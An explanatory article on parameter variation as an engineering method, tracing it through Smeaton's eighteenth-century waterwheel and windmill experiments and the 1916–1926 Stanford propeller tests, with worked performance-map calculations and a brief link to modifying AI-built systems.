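# Parameter variation: engineering knowledge gained by systematic testing without an underlying theory

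## What parameter variation is and what it can tell an engineer

Parameter variation is a method of engineering research in which an investigator repeatedly measures the performance of a device or process while systematically changing its defining features or operating conditions. Engineers use it when they need to know how a design will perform and have no reliable way to calculate the answer. They applied it to waterwheels in the eighteenth century and to aircraft propellers in the early twentieth, and developers of language models (AI programs that learn from large amounts of text) now use it to choose training settings. Its results are also relevant to the newer problem of how to change AI-built systems when nobody can explain how they work. These systems are circuits, programs and trained models designed mainly by an automated search or an AI model.

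The usual definition of parameter variation comes from Walter Vincenti (1917–2019), who had done this sort of testing himself. He spent seventeen years as a research engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, then became a professor at Stanford University in 1957 and later a historian of technology. In *What Engineers Know*, a 1997 interview in *Invention & Technology*, he recalled looking for something to write about "with a minimum of additional work" and settling on the propeller tests that two Stanford professors had run between 1916 and 1926. Those tests became one of the five case studies in his 1990 book, *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. *Walter G. Vincenti* (Corn, 2026), a memorial by a Stanford colleague, connects his historical work to his rejection of the idea that engineering is simply applied science.

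Zwart (2022) quotes Vincenti's full definition of parameter variation in *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*. The definition covers two kinds of parameter. Some describe the device, such as the number, width and angle of a propeller's blades. Others describe its operating conditions, such as the speed of the aircraft and the rate at which the propeller turns. The designer settles the number of blades once, but the aircraft's speed changes throughout every flight, so a test of one propeller at one speed gives very little to design with. In Zwart's breakdown of the method, the investigator identifies the relevant variables, varies them systematically, and tabulates the results. Much depends on the first step, because the tables will leave out any variable the investigator overlooks.

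### The performance map

The record that parameter variation leaves is a performance map. In mathematical form it is a function

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where y is the measured performance, some of the x's describe the device and the rest describe its operating conditions. The engineer has no formula for f at the outset. What the tests supply is its value at the tested points, give or take the error of measurement. Between those points the engineer interpolates, on the assumption that performance changes smoothly from one to the next. The mapped region is the range and combinations of settings that the tests covered.

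Ship propellers provide a well-developed example. From the 1930s to the 1970s, according to Zwart, the Wageningen B-screw series grew to 120 model propellers, each with its thrust and torque (the twisting force needed to turn it) measured. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare write the map for such propellers as

thrust coefficient = f₁(J, P/D, AE/A0, Z, Rn, t/c)

with a second function, f₂, of the same variables for torque. Four of the six describe the propeller. P/D is its pitch (how far it would screw forward in one turn through a solid) divided by its diameter, AE/A0 compares the area of the blades with the area of the disc they sweep, Z is the number of blades, and t/c is blade thickness over blade width. The other two describe the flow it works in: J is the distance it actually advances in one turn, measured in diameters, and Rn, the Reynolds number, compares the fluid's inertia with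 its viscosity. The notes then replace the tables with fitted polynomials, 39 terms for thrust and 47 for torque, and get the efficiency from the two as (J/2π) × (thrust coefficient/torque coefficient). A fitted model like this, which predicts a test result so that most designs need no test, is a surrogate model.

A performance map provides counterfactual knowledge because it covers designs nobody built and settings nobody chose. If a ship's propeller has a pitch ratio of 0.8, an engineer can read from the map what thrust a ratio of 1.0 would have given. For the philosopher James Woodward, explaining an outcome means answering such what-if-things-had-been-different questions by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with a plant whose height Y depends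 on water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ by the formula Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is not a law of nature and contains no physiology, but on their account it still explains the plant's height, provided that changing the water or fertilizer would change the height by about the amount the formula gives.

They also call the explanation shallow. A theory of plant physiology would be deeper, since it would presumably still hold where the simple formula broke down. Other philosophers require more of an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports a common view among those who study mechanisms, that a correct relation between input and output does not amount to a description of a mechanism. For example, a randomized trial can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how. An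 engineer planning a change can mostly ignore the argument over the word "explain", but does need to know how far the relation holds. The philosophers' examples show such limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to its extension until someone stretches it too far and it breaks. The plant formula fails if the gardener pours on the whole season's water on the last day, or delivers it with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant, even though the total amount of water is the same.

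Interpolation can also mislead, because a curve that swings wildly can pass through every tested point and be wrong nearly everywhere else. This is why Hitchcock and Woodward require a relation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. One safeguard is to keep some designs back as a check. *Generative Design of Ship Propellers using Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) sampled 3,000 propeller designs, spread evenly over the range of each variable, then trained models on 2,000 and kept 1,000 to validate the results.

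Engineers can interpolate between test results, but they need some theory to predict what happens outside the tested range. *Propeller design* describes how an investigator extended the results of tests on thirteen model propellers to all propellers of the same form "likely to be met in practice". The investigator used a modified blade element theory, which treats a blade as a row of small wing sections. The method had to reproduce the test results throughout their range before the investigator could apply it beyond that range.

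### What "without theory" can mean

An underlying theory here means a set of principles from which an engineer could calculate a new design's performance without testing it. People say engineers worked "without theory" in at least three situations, and it matters which one they mean.

Sometimes engineers have no theory to work from. In the late 1840s the railway engineer Robert Stephenson proposed to carry trains across the Menai Strait in Wales inside two box beams of wrought-iron plate with unsupported spans of 450 feet. Tests showed that the main danger was local buckling in the top of the beam. Nobody had studied this problem, so Stephenson and his colleagues had to rely on experiment. Vincenti, who co-wrote a book about the bridge, said in the interview that few other bridges of its type were built, but that designers of cranes and ships' hulls used what the engineers had learned about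 thin-walled structures.

In other cases, a theory exists but gives wrong numbers or is too hard to use. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes a case from his own supersonic wind tunnel. A new theory, which treated air as free of friction, predicted that a triangular wing would have much less drag if its thickest line lay well forward. His group built one wing with that line at 20 percent of the distance from front to back and another with it at 50 percent. In the tunnel, the wing with the forward line had the higher drag. The engineers coated the wings with a slow-drying liquid and found that air flowed smoothly over only about a quarter of that wing, compared with three quarters of the other. Turbulent flow causes more friction, which the theory had left out, and this reversed the ranking. Vincenti also recalled in the interview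 that flows partly below and partly above the speed of sound were extremely hard to calculate before computers, and that calculations which now take seconds could take weeks or months by hand.

A wrong theory can still help. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) cites a historian's finding that early theoretical predictions about waterwheels were usually wrong, but gave practical engineers a better idea of where to start testing.

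In the remaining situation, a theory identifies which variables matter but does not predict the result. The propeller equation above is an example. Reasoning about physical units shows that, without complications such as bubbles forming on the blades, speed, diameter, rate of turning and the properties of the water can affect the thrust coefficient only through J and the Reynolds number. It does not give f₁, which engineers have to find by testing. This partial theory reduces the number of tests needed and underlies similitude, the rules for when results from a small model carry over to the full-sized device.

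### Maps and searches

An engineer can change one feature after another and measure the results either to map how performance depends on those features or to search for a good design. An engineer who is searching stops after finding a good design, and may learn little about the designs similar to it.

Zwart's study of student engineering projects at Delft University of Technology contains an example of each. One group wanted a stiffer tip for a steerable surgical instrument. They built a tip with straight cables, one whose outer cables made half a turn around it and one whose cables made a full turn, measured all three, and chose the half turn. Nobody learned from this how a quarter turn would do. Another group, working on an artificial arm, measured the force its hook needed to hold objects of different shapes, sizes, weights and stiffnesses, repeating every measurement ten times. No single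 value among their results is of much interest, but a designer can use the set of them to work out what grip an arm must supply. (The hook needed more force than the standard law of friction predicts, another theory with the wrong number.)

The two purposes call for different standards. Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, judge test plans by how much they improve the design rather than by how efficiently they estimate each feature's effect. In an adaptive one-factor-at-a-time plan, the engineer changes one feature, keeps the change if it helps, and moves on to the next. For seven features with two settings each, this means testing eight of the 128 possible designs. These tests may well lead to a good design, but they can't show in general how the features combine. They can easily miss an interaction, in which the effect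 of changing one feature depends on the setting of another. Frey and colleagues therefore compared the plans at different strengths of interaction and experimental error, using simulations based on 27 published experiments that had tested every combination.

One programme of tests can serve several of these purposes. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* finds that Smeaton used parameter variation in the eighteenth century to optimise machines, test hypotheses and arrive at general maxims. A search also produces a partial map if the engineer keeps the results for rejected designs, with many results along the path the search took and none elsewhere.

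### Safe modification

A safe modification is a change to a working system that has its intended effect and no unacceptable side effects. The second requirement is much harder to meet. Zwart notes that engineers seeking practical knowledge typically have to consider collateral damage, which someone testing a scientific hypothesis can ignore. In the propeller data of *Generative Design of Ship Propellers using Conditional Flow Matching*, a two-bladed propeller can reach a higher maximum efficiency than a five-bladed one but typically cannot produce as much thrust. An engineer who measured only efficiency would count the change from five blades to two as a success, but the ship might be unable to keep its speed.

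Whether a performance map is enough for a safe modification depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to both waterwheels and AI-built systems.

1. Did the tests vary the feature that is about to change? The plant formula gives a gardener no help with a change of soil.

2. Did they vary it in combination with the other features? Tests of each feature alone cover its range, but a change to two features at once may still fall outside the mapped region.

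3. Did they measure every output that matters? The B-screw functions give thrust and torque, and from those efficiency. An engineer worried about noise or about the strength of the blades has to look elsewhere.

4. Do the test conditions match the conditions of use? The polynomials in the MIT notes hold for a Reynolds number of two million and leave out blade thickness, so a designer working under other conditions has to add corrections.

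5. Does the system stay the same after testing? Blades wear, springs stretch, and the owner of a computer program may update it. The map describes the system as it was when the engineer measured it.

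## Smeaton's waterwheel experiments, 1752 to 1759

John Smeaton, an English maker of mathematical instruments who later became a well-known engineer, began testing model waterwheels in the early 1750s. Mill builders had two main kinds of wheel. In an undershot wheel, a stream pushes against flat boards, called floats, at the bottom of the wheel. In an overshot wheel, water pours into buckets near the top and turns the wheel by its weight. The standard books disagreed about which was better, and two authorities differed by a factor of sixty. Smeaton, in *An Experimental Examination of the Quantity and Proportion of Mechanic Power* (1776), recalled that the French engineer Belidor credited the undershot wheel with six times the work of the overshot. Desaguliers, an English writer on mechanics, reported from experience that a good overshot wheel ground as much corn as an undershot wheel while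 using a tenth of the water.

### Parent's theory of the undershot wheel

Desaguliers did have a theory of how fast an undershot wheel should turn. It came from Antoine Parent of the French Academy of Sciences, who applied calculus to the problem in 1704. Let a be the speed of the water and u the speed of the floats. The water catches up with the floats at a speed of a − u, and Parent took its force on them to grow as the square of that. Work per minute is force times speed, so

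work per minute ∝ u(a − u)²

The slope of this curve is proportional to (a − u)(a − 3u), which puts the peak at u = a/3, so the wheel should run at one third of the water's speed. The water then meets the floats at two thirds of its full speed and pushes with (2/3)², or 4/9, of the force it would exert on a stopped wheel. Multiplying this force by the wheel's relative speed of 1/3 gives 4/27, so on this theory even a frictionless wheel could pump no more than about 15 percent of the water back up to the reservoir.

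The Scottish mathematician Colin Maclaurin adopted the same result. It stayed in print for a long time and, according to *The Most Original* in Invention & Technology, misled the American inventor James Rumsey, who had learned it from Desaguliers.

### The model wheel

Smeaton's undershot wheel was about two feet across, had 24 floats and ran in a close-fitting channel. He pumped water to a cistern and let it out onto the wheel through an adjustable sluice gate. The axle wound a cord that lifted a pan of weights, and a sliding catch let him connect or release the cord while the wheel was running. The Science Museum Group's *Smeaton's Apparatus for Determining the Efficiency of Water Wheels* lists a full-size replica in mahogany and brass that weighs 84 kg.

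Smeaton's *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759) explains how he found the speed of the water, the friction of the machine and the quantity of water used "without having recourse to theory". A wheel with no load and no friction would turn as fast as the water, but a real wheel turns more slowly. To measure the water's speed, he therefore wound the cord the other way, so that the weights helped turn the wheel, and adjusted them until it turned equally fast with the water running and with the water shut off. The weights were then just making up for friction, and the water was neither pushing the wheel nor holding it back, so the rim was moving at the speed of the water.

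To measure friction, Smeaton first noted how fast the wheel turned under its best load, then found the weight that would drive it at that speed without water. He measured the flow of water with a carefully made pump that delivered the same amount at every stroke, counting the strokes per minute needed to keep the water level in the cistern constant.

### One set of trials

Smeaton printed one set of trials in full. With the sluice at its smallest opening and 30 inches of water behind it, he put more and more weight in the pan and counted the turns.

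| Weight in the pan (lb) | Turns per minute | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 6 | 36¼ | 217½ |
| 7 | 33¾ | 236¼ |
| 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 9 | 26½ | 238½ |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 11 | 16½ | 181½ |

The wheel stopped at 12 lb. The product of weight and turns peaks at 8 lb and 30 turns, but any weight from 7 to 9 lb gives a product within 2 percent of that peak.

To compare the wheel's output with what the water could supply, Smeaton defined power as weight multiplied by the height it falls or rises in a given time. At 30 turns a minute, the cord lifted the pan 135 inches. The load was 9.375 lb, made up of 8 lb in the pan, 10 ounces for the pan and its pulley, and 12 ounces for friction. Multiplying this load by 135 inches gives the wheel's output, or effect, as 1266. The pump delivered 264.7 lb of water a minute, which Smeaton reckoned had fallen 15 inches, giving a power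 of 3970. The wheel therefore turned about 32 percent of the water's power into useful work.

The 15 inches came from theory. Smeaton had measured the speed of the water as 86 turns of the wheel a minute, or 8.96 feet per second. To convert this into a height, he used what he called a "common maxim of hydrostatics", that water spouts from an opening as fast as a body would be moving after falling from the surface of the reservoir. His evidence, given in a footnote, was that fountains rise nearly to the height of their reservoirs. He called the resulting height the virtual head, and here it was only half the real depth of the water. The figure of 32 percent depends on this rule, but the best load can be found from the table without it.

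### Twenty-seven sets and four maxims

Smeaton repeated the procedure 27 times, with 6 to 33 inches of water in the cistern and six openings of the sluice. The power of the water varied about twelvefold from the weakest set to the strongest. He used the deepest water only with the smallest opening, and the largest opening only with the shallowest water, so he had no results for deep water with a large opening. He hardly varied the wheel. In one later trial he reduced the number of floats from 24 to 12, which lost some of the effect because more water slipped under them. He then recovered nearly all of it by fitting a curved floor beneath the wheel.

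From the table he drew four maxims, each of which he said held "nearly":

- With the same virtual head, the effect is proportional to the quantity of water.
- With the same quantity of water, the effect is proportional to the virtual head.
- With the same quantity of water, the effect is proportional to the square of the water's speed.
- With the same opening, the effect is proportional to the cube of the water's speed.

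The four maxims are not fully independent. Smeaton calculated the virtual head from the square of the speed, so the second and third maxims are the same claim. The fourth follows from the first and third, because water moving twice as fast through a fixed opening also delivers twice the quantity. All four can be written as one formula, effect = k × quantity of water × virtual head, with k close to 0.3.

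The fit was good but not perfect, with a worst error of about an eighth. Two of the sets had the same virtual head of 7.29 inches and used 161 and 355 lb of water a minute. Scaling up from the smaller predicts an effect of 723 for the larger, but Smeaton measured 785. He also noticed that in nearly all his examples of the last three maxims, the weaker stream produced less effect than its maxim predicted. He admitted that, taken strictly, this meant the effect grew faster than the maxims predicted. He preferred to attribute the difference to friction or some other disadvantage that he had failed to count in the weaker trials, and concluded that the maxims would hold for large mills.

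### Where the theory failed

Parent's theory and Smeaton's table can be compared on three quantities.

| At the best load | Parent's theory | Smeaton's 27 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of wheel ÷ speed of water | 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Load ÷ load that stops the wheel | 0.44 | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Effect ÷ power of the water | 0.15 | 0.28 to 0.32 |

The specimen set could not have refuted Parent's theory on speed alone, because one third of the water's speed would have been about 29 turns a minute, well within the flat top of the curve. The results clearly disagreed with the theory on speed at the larger openings, where the best speed rose to about half that of the water. The theory's figure for force was far too low even in the specimen set. Smeaton calculated that the water pushed on the moving floats with nearly the whole weight of a column as wide as the stream and as high as the virtual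 head, while the theory allowed only 4/9 of that weight.

Desaguliers had also taught that doubling the speed of the water gives four times the work, but Smeaton found that it gives eight times. Desaguliers had counted the greater force on the floats but had overlooked that the wheel can also turn twice as fast.

Smeaton traced the failure to the theory's assumption that the wheel stood in an open river, where water that has struck a float can escape on all sides. His wheel filled its channel, so the water could escape only by moving along with the wheel. He also saw that a sheet of water less than a quarter of an inch thick rose when it hit a float and pressed on the float's full three-inch height. If the floats had been only as high as the sheet, as the theory also assumed, much of the water would have gone over the top. After writing this, he came across a passage by the mathematician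 Leonhard Euler, who had put the force in such a case at nearly double but, as far as Smeaton could find, had given no proof and made no use of it.

A small change to Parent's calculation shows how much the channel matters. If all the water must leave at the wheel's speed, u, the force is proportional to a − u, where a is the water's initial speed, instead of (a − u)². Work per minute is then proportional to u(a − u), which peaks at u = a/2, and the wheel delivers half of the water's power. Smeaton gave the same two limits in 1776. He thought real wheels did best a little below half speed because of air resistance and because a fast wheel scatters some of the water.

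### Overshot wheels

For the second part of the work, Smeaton fitted an overshot wheel of the same diameter with 36 buckets and ran 16 sets of trials. The wheel delivered about two thirds of the water's power on average, twice the proportion he had found for the undershot wheel. This contradicted an argument he had set out at the start, that equal quantities of water falling through equal heights should do equal work, whether they strike a float at the bottom or sink slowly in a bucket. He concluded that when water strikes a float, it loses part of its power in changing shape.

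The comparison favored the undershot wheel because Smeaton rated it on the virtual head, which excluded losses through the sluice, but rated the overshot wheel on the whole descent. The undershot wheel's efficiency, measured against the real depth of water in the cistern, was only 16 percent in the specimen set and about 25 percent with the largest openings.

Smeaton's model overshot wheel did the most work at about 20 turns a minute. It did about a twentieth less at 30 turns and a quarter less at 40, and it moved irregularly below about 18. He nevertheless advised builders to choose the speed that matched 30 turns, a little over three feet per second at the rim, because a slower wheel needs bigger buckets and the extra water strains every part of the mill. His apparatus did not measure strain, so this advice had to come from his experience of building.

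### Windmill sails

Natural wind was too changeable for measurement, so Smeaton moved the sails through still air. He mounted them on a long arm and swung it round in a circle by pulling a cord in time with a pendulum. He made 19 sets of trials with sails 21 inches long. This time he varied the design itself, changing the sails' angle, twist, shape and amount of cloth.

Parent also had a theory of windmill sails, under which flat sails should stand at 35 degrees to the plane in which they turn. In Smeaton's trials this angle gave the lowest product of turns and load, 318. Flat sails at 15 to 18 degrees, the angle millers commonly used, gave about 460. Sails twisted according to a theorem of Maclaurin's gave 462, and 527 after Smeaton turned them a further 6 degrees. The Dutch pattern, slightly hollow towards the wind, reached 639. Yet Parent's sails needed the greatest load for their area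 to bring them to a stop, so his angle was good for starting a mill from rest, though bad for one already turning.

The best sail angle also depended on the sail's width. When Smeaton added a triangle of cloth to each Dutch sail, the best angle at the tip moved from 7½ to 10 degrees and the product rose to 820. Settling the angle before testing the width would therefore have missed the best design. Adding more cloth after that helped less and less, and once the sails covered more than about seven eighths of the circle, it made performance worse because the wind had no gaps to escape through.

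Some of Smeaton's nine maxims for windmills rest on measurement. For example, he tested sails at one wind speed and then at double that speed, and found that the effect grows slightly more slowly than the cube of the wind speed. He proved others by geometry, including the one a builder would need most, that the effect of similar sails grows as the square of their length.

### From the model to the mill

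Smeaton opened his paper by warning that a model is "more apt to lead us from the truth than towards it" unless the experimenter works out how it differs from the full-sized machine. He added that, even then, only trials at full size could settle the best design. He had made most of the experiments in 1752 and 1753, but did not present them to the Royal Society until 1759, after he had tried out his conclusions in working mills. Engineers who test model propellers face the same problem and have formal rules of similitude for it, whereas Smeaton relied on his maxims and the mills he built.

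Smeaton gave figures for one mill, which crushed rape seed for oil. By his rules, a windmill with enlarged sails 30 feet long should do the work of about 3⅔ horses in a fresh wind. Such sails drove this mill's stones at 7 turns a minute, while two horses harnessed to the same stones managed barely 3½. The sails were therefore doing the work of about four horses, close to the prediction, even though he had derived his rule from sails 21 inches long. The test was rough, though, because he inferred the wind speed from the turning of the sails, using another of his rules.

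In 1776 Smeaton reported that he had since directed the building of many mills on these principles, and that their performance had always agreed with his calculations. The Mills Archive's *John Smeaton F R S 1724 1792* lists 54 watermills and 6 windmills that he designed. The claim about their performance is Smeaton's own, but his clients would soon have noticed if a mill did only half the work he had promised.

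### Exploring and testing at once

Philosophers of science would call much of what Smeaton did exploratory experimentation, Friedrich Steinle's term for research in which the investigator varies many conditions to find stable rules, with no developed theory to test. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) cites Steinle for the idea that scientists explore in this way when theories are "either absent or in turmoil", which fairly describes books that disagreed by sixty to one.

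Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, picks out four features in Steinle's account, which is based largely on early research into electricity and magnetism. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically, looks for rules of the form "if this, then that", often has to revise old concepts or form new ones, and tries to build an arrangement that shows the rule clearly. Smeaton's work has all four features, with the virtual head as his new concept and the counterweight that cancelled friction as part of the arrangement. His experiments can count as exploratory even though he knew from the start that he wanted the most work from a given stream. Elliott makes a similar argument about toxicology, pointing out that Steinle's own experimenters sometimes had a fairly clear idea of the effect they were looking for, and were exploring because they didn't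 know the rules that governed it.

Andrew Morris, in *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, argues that Smeaton explored, tested hypotheses and optimised in the same research, and so worked as both a scientist and an engineer. Morris argues against the view, common among historians of technology in the 1990s, that Smeaton merely made the craftsman's way of working more systematic. The windmill trials support Morris's reading well. Smeaton tested Parent's angle with the set at 35 degrees, searched for the best sail with the sets that followed, and derived the maxims from the results at two wind speeds.

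Exploration and theory testing are harder to separate in the waterwheel experiments. In 1759 Smeaton mentioned the theory of the undershot wheel almost in passing, as something "remarkable" that had turned up in the results. But in 1776 he recalled beginning the experiments after finding Parent's conclusions "far from the truth". Morris notes that Smeaton stressed the exploratory side of his work when writing for the Royal Society, but not in his book for the general public on building the Eddystone lighthouse. The 1759 paper may therefore make the research look more open-ended than it was.

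## The Stanford propeller tests, 1916 to 1926

An aircraft propeller has to suit both the engine and the airframe. An engine gives its full power only near a certain number of turns per minute. A propeller that is too hard to turn holds the engine below that speed, and one that is too easy to turn lets it race. The propeller must also supply the thrust the aircraft needs at its flying speed. In his 1925 lecture *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, Taylor called the propeller the "middleman" between engine and airframe.

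Designers had two theories to help them. One considers only the air that the propeller throws backwards. If the aircraft flies at speed v and the propeller adds a further speed u to the air, some energy always stays behind in the moving air, and the efficiency cannot exceed

1/(1 + u/2v)

The formula favours a large propeller that pushes a lot of air gently, but it contains nothing about the shape of the blades. Blade element theory does start from the shape, treating a blade as a series of small wing sections. But each section on a turning blade meets air that the blades have already disturbed, so the designer has to correct figures measured on ordinary wings. A later NACA report, *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, compared such calculations with wind tunnel results and found the state of the corrections "far from satisfactory".

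NACA paid for propeller tests at Stanford by William F. Durand, a former naval engineer who had run the mechanical engineering department since 1904, and his colleague Everett Lesley. According to Painter's *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (2023), they worked under a $4,000 contract and tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926.

### The wind tunnel

Durand and Lesley installed their tunnel in the autumn and winter of 1916–17. In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand credits Lesley with most of the instruments and with running the experiments after April 1917, when Durand left for wartime work in Washington. A fan 11 feet across drew air out of a nearly airtight room. Fresh air entered through a nozzle with a throat 5.5 feet wide, crossed the room as an open stream and left through a duct leading to the fan. The model propellers, 3 feet in diameter, turned in the middle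 of this stream. Most runs used wind speeds of about 30 and 40 miles per hour.

The propeller shaft could slide lengthwise, so the propeller's pull passed through a lever to a beam scale, which the operator could read to a hundredth of a pound. A coiled spring in the drive shaft measured torque by twisting under load. A disc on each side of the spring carried a metal contact on its edge, and a telephone receiver clicked only when both contacts passed under their brushes at the same instant. When the spring twisted, the clicks stopped, and the operator moved one brush around the shaft until they returned. The angle he had moved the brush gave the twist.

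Like Smeaton, the investigators corrected their results for friction in the apparatus. They ran the shaft with a dummy hub before and after each propeller test and subtracted the torque it needed. They also checked daily how the pressure drop in the room related to wind speed, and the relation never changed by more than about 1 percent.

A stream only 5.5 feet wide might have squeezed the flow around a 3-foot propeller, so the experimenters narrowed it to see whether the results changed. At 5 feet the thrust and torque stayed the same, so the full stream was wide enough. Thrust and torque rose by 2 or 3 percent at 4.5 feet and by 6 to 7 percent at 4 feet.

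### Forty-eight propellers

For the first series, Durand chose five features of the blades and gave each of them two or three settings.

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Pitch ÷ diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, varying |
| Mean blade width ÷ radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | nearly parallel sides, curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | flat, cambered (arched) |

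These settings allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and Durand had a model made for each. Everything else stayed the same. All the models were 36 inches in diameter, shaped by hand from sugar pine, and had two blades, so the series provides no data on three-bladed propellers.

Because the set was complete, Durand could compare 24 pairs of propellers that differed only in blade outline, another 24 that differed only in width, and so on. He could also see whether an effect held across the other settings. Blades with nearly parallel sides generally took more power than tapering ones at the same operating condition, but in four of the 24 pairs the two were practically equal, and in two pairs the tapering blade took more. Cambered blades took 11 to 35 percent more power than flat-faced ones, and the difference was greater in narrow blades than in wide ones. Testing camber on a single width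 would not have revealed this interaction.

Durand found the flat-faced blades markedly more efficient. Narrow blades were usually more efficient than wide ones, although the order reversed for some cambered pairs when the propeller was turning fast and advancing slowly. Uniform pitch had a slight advantage over varying pitch, but in a number of pairs he could hardly tell the efficiency curves apart. He had tested only one way of varying the pitch, and he noted that another might do better than uniform pitch.

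### From measurements to coefficients

Durand and Lesley converted their measurements into quantities without units, which a designer can apply to propellers of other sizes and speeds. The raw measurements would have applied only to 3-foot propellers in Stanford's air. Taylor's lecture explains the reasoning behind the conversion, called dimensional analysis. A physical law can't depend on whether the engineer measures in feet or metres, so it must be possible to write the law using only combinations of quantities in which the units cancel.

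The thrust T of a propeller of a given shape can be assumed to depend on the air density ρ, its turns per second n, its diameter D and its forward speed V. Thrust is a force, so its units are mass × length ÷ time². Dividing T by suitable powers of ρ, n and D cancels these units.

- Density is the only one of the three that contains mass, so ρ appears once.
- Turns per second contribute 1/time, so matching 1/time² requires n².
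- Density contributes 1/length³, so matching a single length requires D⁴.

The result is the thrust coefficient. The same steps for power P, whose units are mass × length² ÷ time³, give the power coefficient, and speed needs only n and D:

thrust coefficient C_T = T/(ρn²D⁴)

power coefficient C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵)

advance ratio = V/(nD)

The advance ratio is the J of the ship-propeller equations, the distance advanced per turn in diameters. If the list of causes is complete, C_T and C_P for a given shape can depend on nothing else. Efficiency follows directly, because it is useful power divided by the power supplied:

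efficiency = TV/P = (C_T/C_P) × V/(nD)

Runs at different wind speeds and turning speeds thus reduce to two curves for each propeller. In the first report Durand divided thrust by V²D², while the later reports used n²D⁴, which changes the plotted values but not the information they contain.

Durand's sample problem shows how to read a chart. A propeller 8 feet across, shaped like his model No. 1, makes 1,200 turns a minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour at an altitude of 3,000 feet. The propeller makes 20 turns a second and the aircraft travels 105.6 feet a second, so the advance ratio is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66. From the curves at 0.66, Durand obtained a thrust of 347 pounds, a torque of 393 pound-feet and an efficiency of 74 percent. Turning the propeller at this speed against that torque takes about 90 horsepower.

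The curves also showed that a propeller can keep pulling when its advance ratio exceeds its pitch ratio. One of the later Stanford models, with a pitch ratio of 0.7, pulled until its advance ratio reached about 0.95, although it might seem that it should stop at 0.7. Blade thickness is part of the reason. Taylor noted that thicker blades behave as if they had more pitch.

### Choosing a propeller

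A designer usually has the opposite problem from Durand's sample. The engine and the speed of the aircraft are known, and the propeller is not. Suppose an engine gives 180 horsepower at 1,800 turns a minute, and the aircraft is to fly at 120 miles per hour near sea level. The difficulty is that the unknown diameter appears in both the power coefficient and the advance ratio. Dividing the first by the fifth power of the second removes it:

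C_P ÷ (V/nD)⁵ = Pn²/(ρV⁵)

All the quantities on the right are known. With P = 99,000 foot-pounds per second, n = 30, V = 176 feet per second and ρ = 0.00238 slugs per cubic foot, the right side equals 0.222. The designer then looks for the point on each propeller's curve where the left side has the same value.

*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) contains suitable tables. For a model with a pitch ratio of 0.7, C_P is 0.0426 at an advance ratio of 0.70 and 0.0388 at 0.75. Dividing each C_P by the fifth power of its advance ratio gives 0.253 and 0.164. The required value lies between these, at an advance ratio of about 0.715. The diameter is then 176/(30 × 0.715), or 8.2 feet. Repeating the calculation for two other models with blades of similar proportions gives three propellers to choose from.

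| Pitch ratio | Advance ratio | Diameter (feet) | Efficiency | Useful horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 8.7 | 68% | 122 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 8.2 | 75% | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 7.8 | 79% | 142 |

The designer would choose the propeller with the most pitch, at least for level flight. Lesley later flight-tested full-sized propellers of these three shapes. They were 8.5, 8.2 and 7.8 feet across, very close to the calculated sizes. The simple theory of moving air does not help with this choice, because it puts the maximum efficiency of all three at about 95 percent, and slightly higher for the largest propeller, which ranks last in the tunnel data.

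The table shows the effect of a greater pitch only when the designer also changes the diameter to suit. If the diameter stays at 8.2 feet and only the pitch ratio rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the curves give a C_P of about 0.054 instead of 0.0415 at the same speed and turns a minute. The propeller would then need about 235 horsepower, more than the engine can produce. If the engine's torque stays roughly constant, the engine slows to about 1,650 turns a minute and produces only 165 horsepower. The efficiency rises to 79 percent, but the useful power falls from 135 to 130 horsepower.

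The charts also show that the higher pitch is less efficient when the aircraft is moving slowly and the engine is turning fast. At an advance ratio of 0.3, the model with a pitch ratio of 0.6 is 56 percent efficient and the one with 0.8 is 51 percent efficient. A propeller chosen for speed is therefore at a disadvantage early in the take-off run. Painter notes that the Stanford results became even more influential once engineers had learned to change a propeller's pitch during flight.

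Durand drew logarithmic charts so that designers would not have to work out fifth powers by hand. They could lay off lines on the charts for air density, turning speed and diameter, then find the efficiency with dividers or a strip of paper. Taylor preferred to plot everything against a single quantity made up of power, turning speed, flying speed and density, which is essentially the square root of the quantity used above.

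### The later models

In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers II* (1919), Durand and Lesley added sixteen models with new shapes or pitch ratios, a model with adjustable pitch, and pairs of left- and right-handed propellers working one behind the other. By 1925, when they published *Experimental research on air propellers, 5*, the combined results covered 80 models. Other investigators could also use the results, and *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used them to check physical explanations of how propellers work.

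Durand then tested thirteen more propellers, labelled A to M, on a different plan. Seven had nearly the same blades but different pitch ratios, from 0.5 to 1.1. The other six all had a pitch ratio of 0.7, with wider, narrower, thicker or thinner blades. Taylor, who recommended changing one variable at a time, found that pitch mattered a great deal and the other variables very little. Among the seven propellers with a pitch ratio of 0.7, the differences in efficiency were hardly larger than the likely measurement errors.

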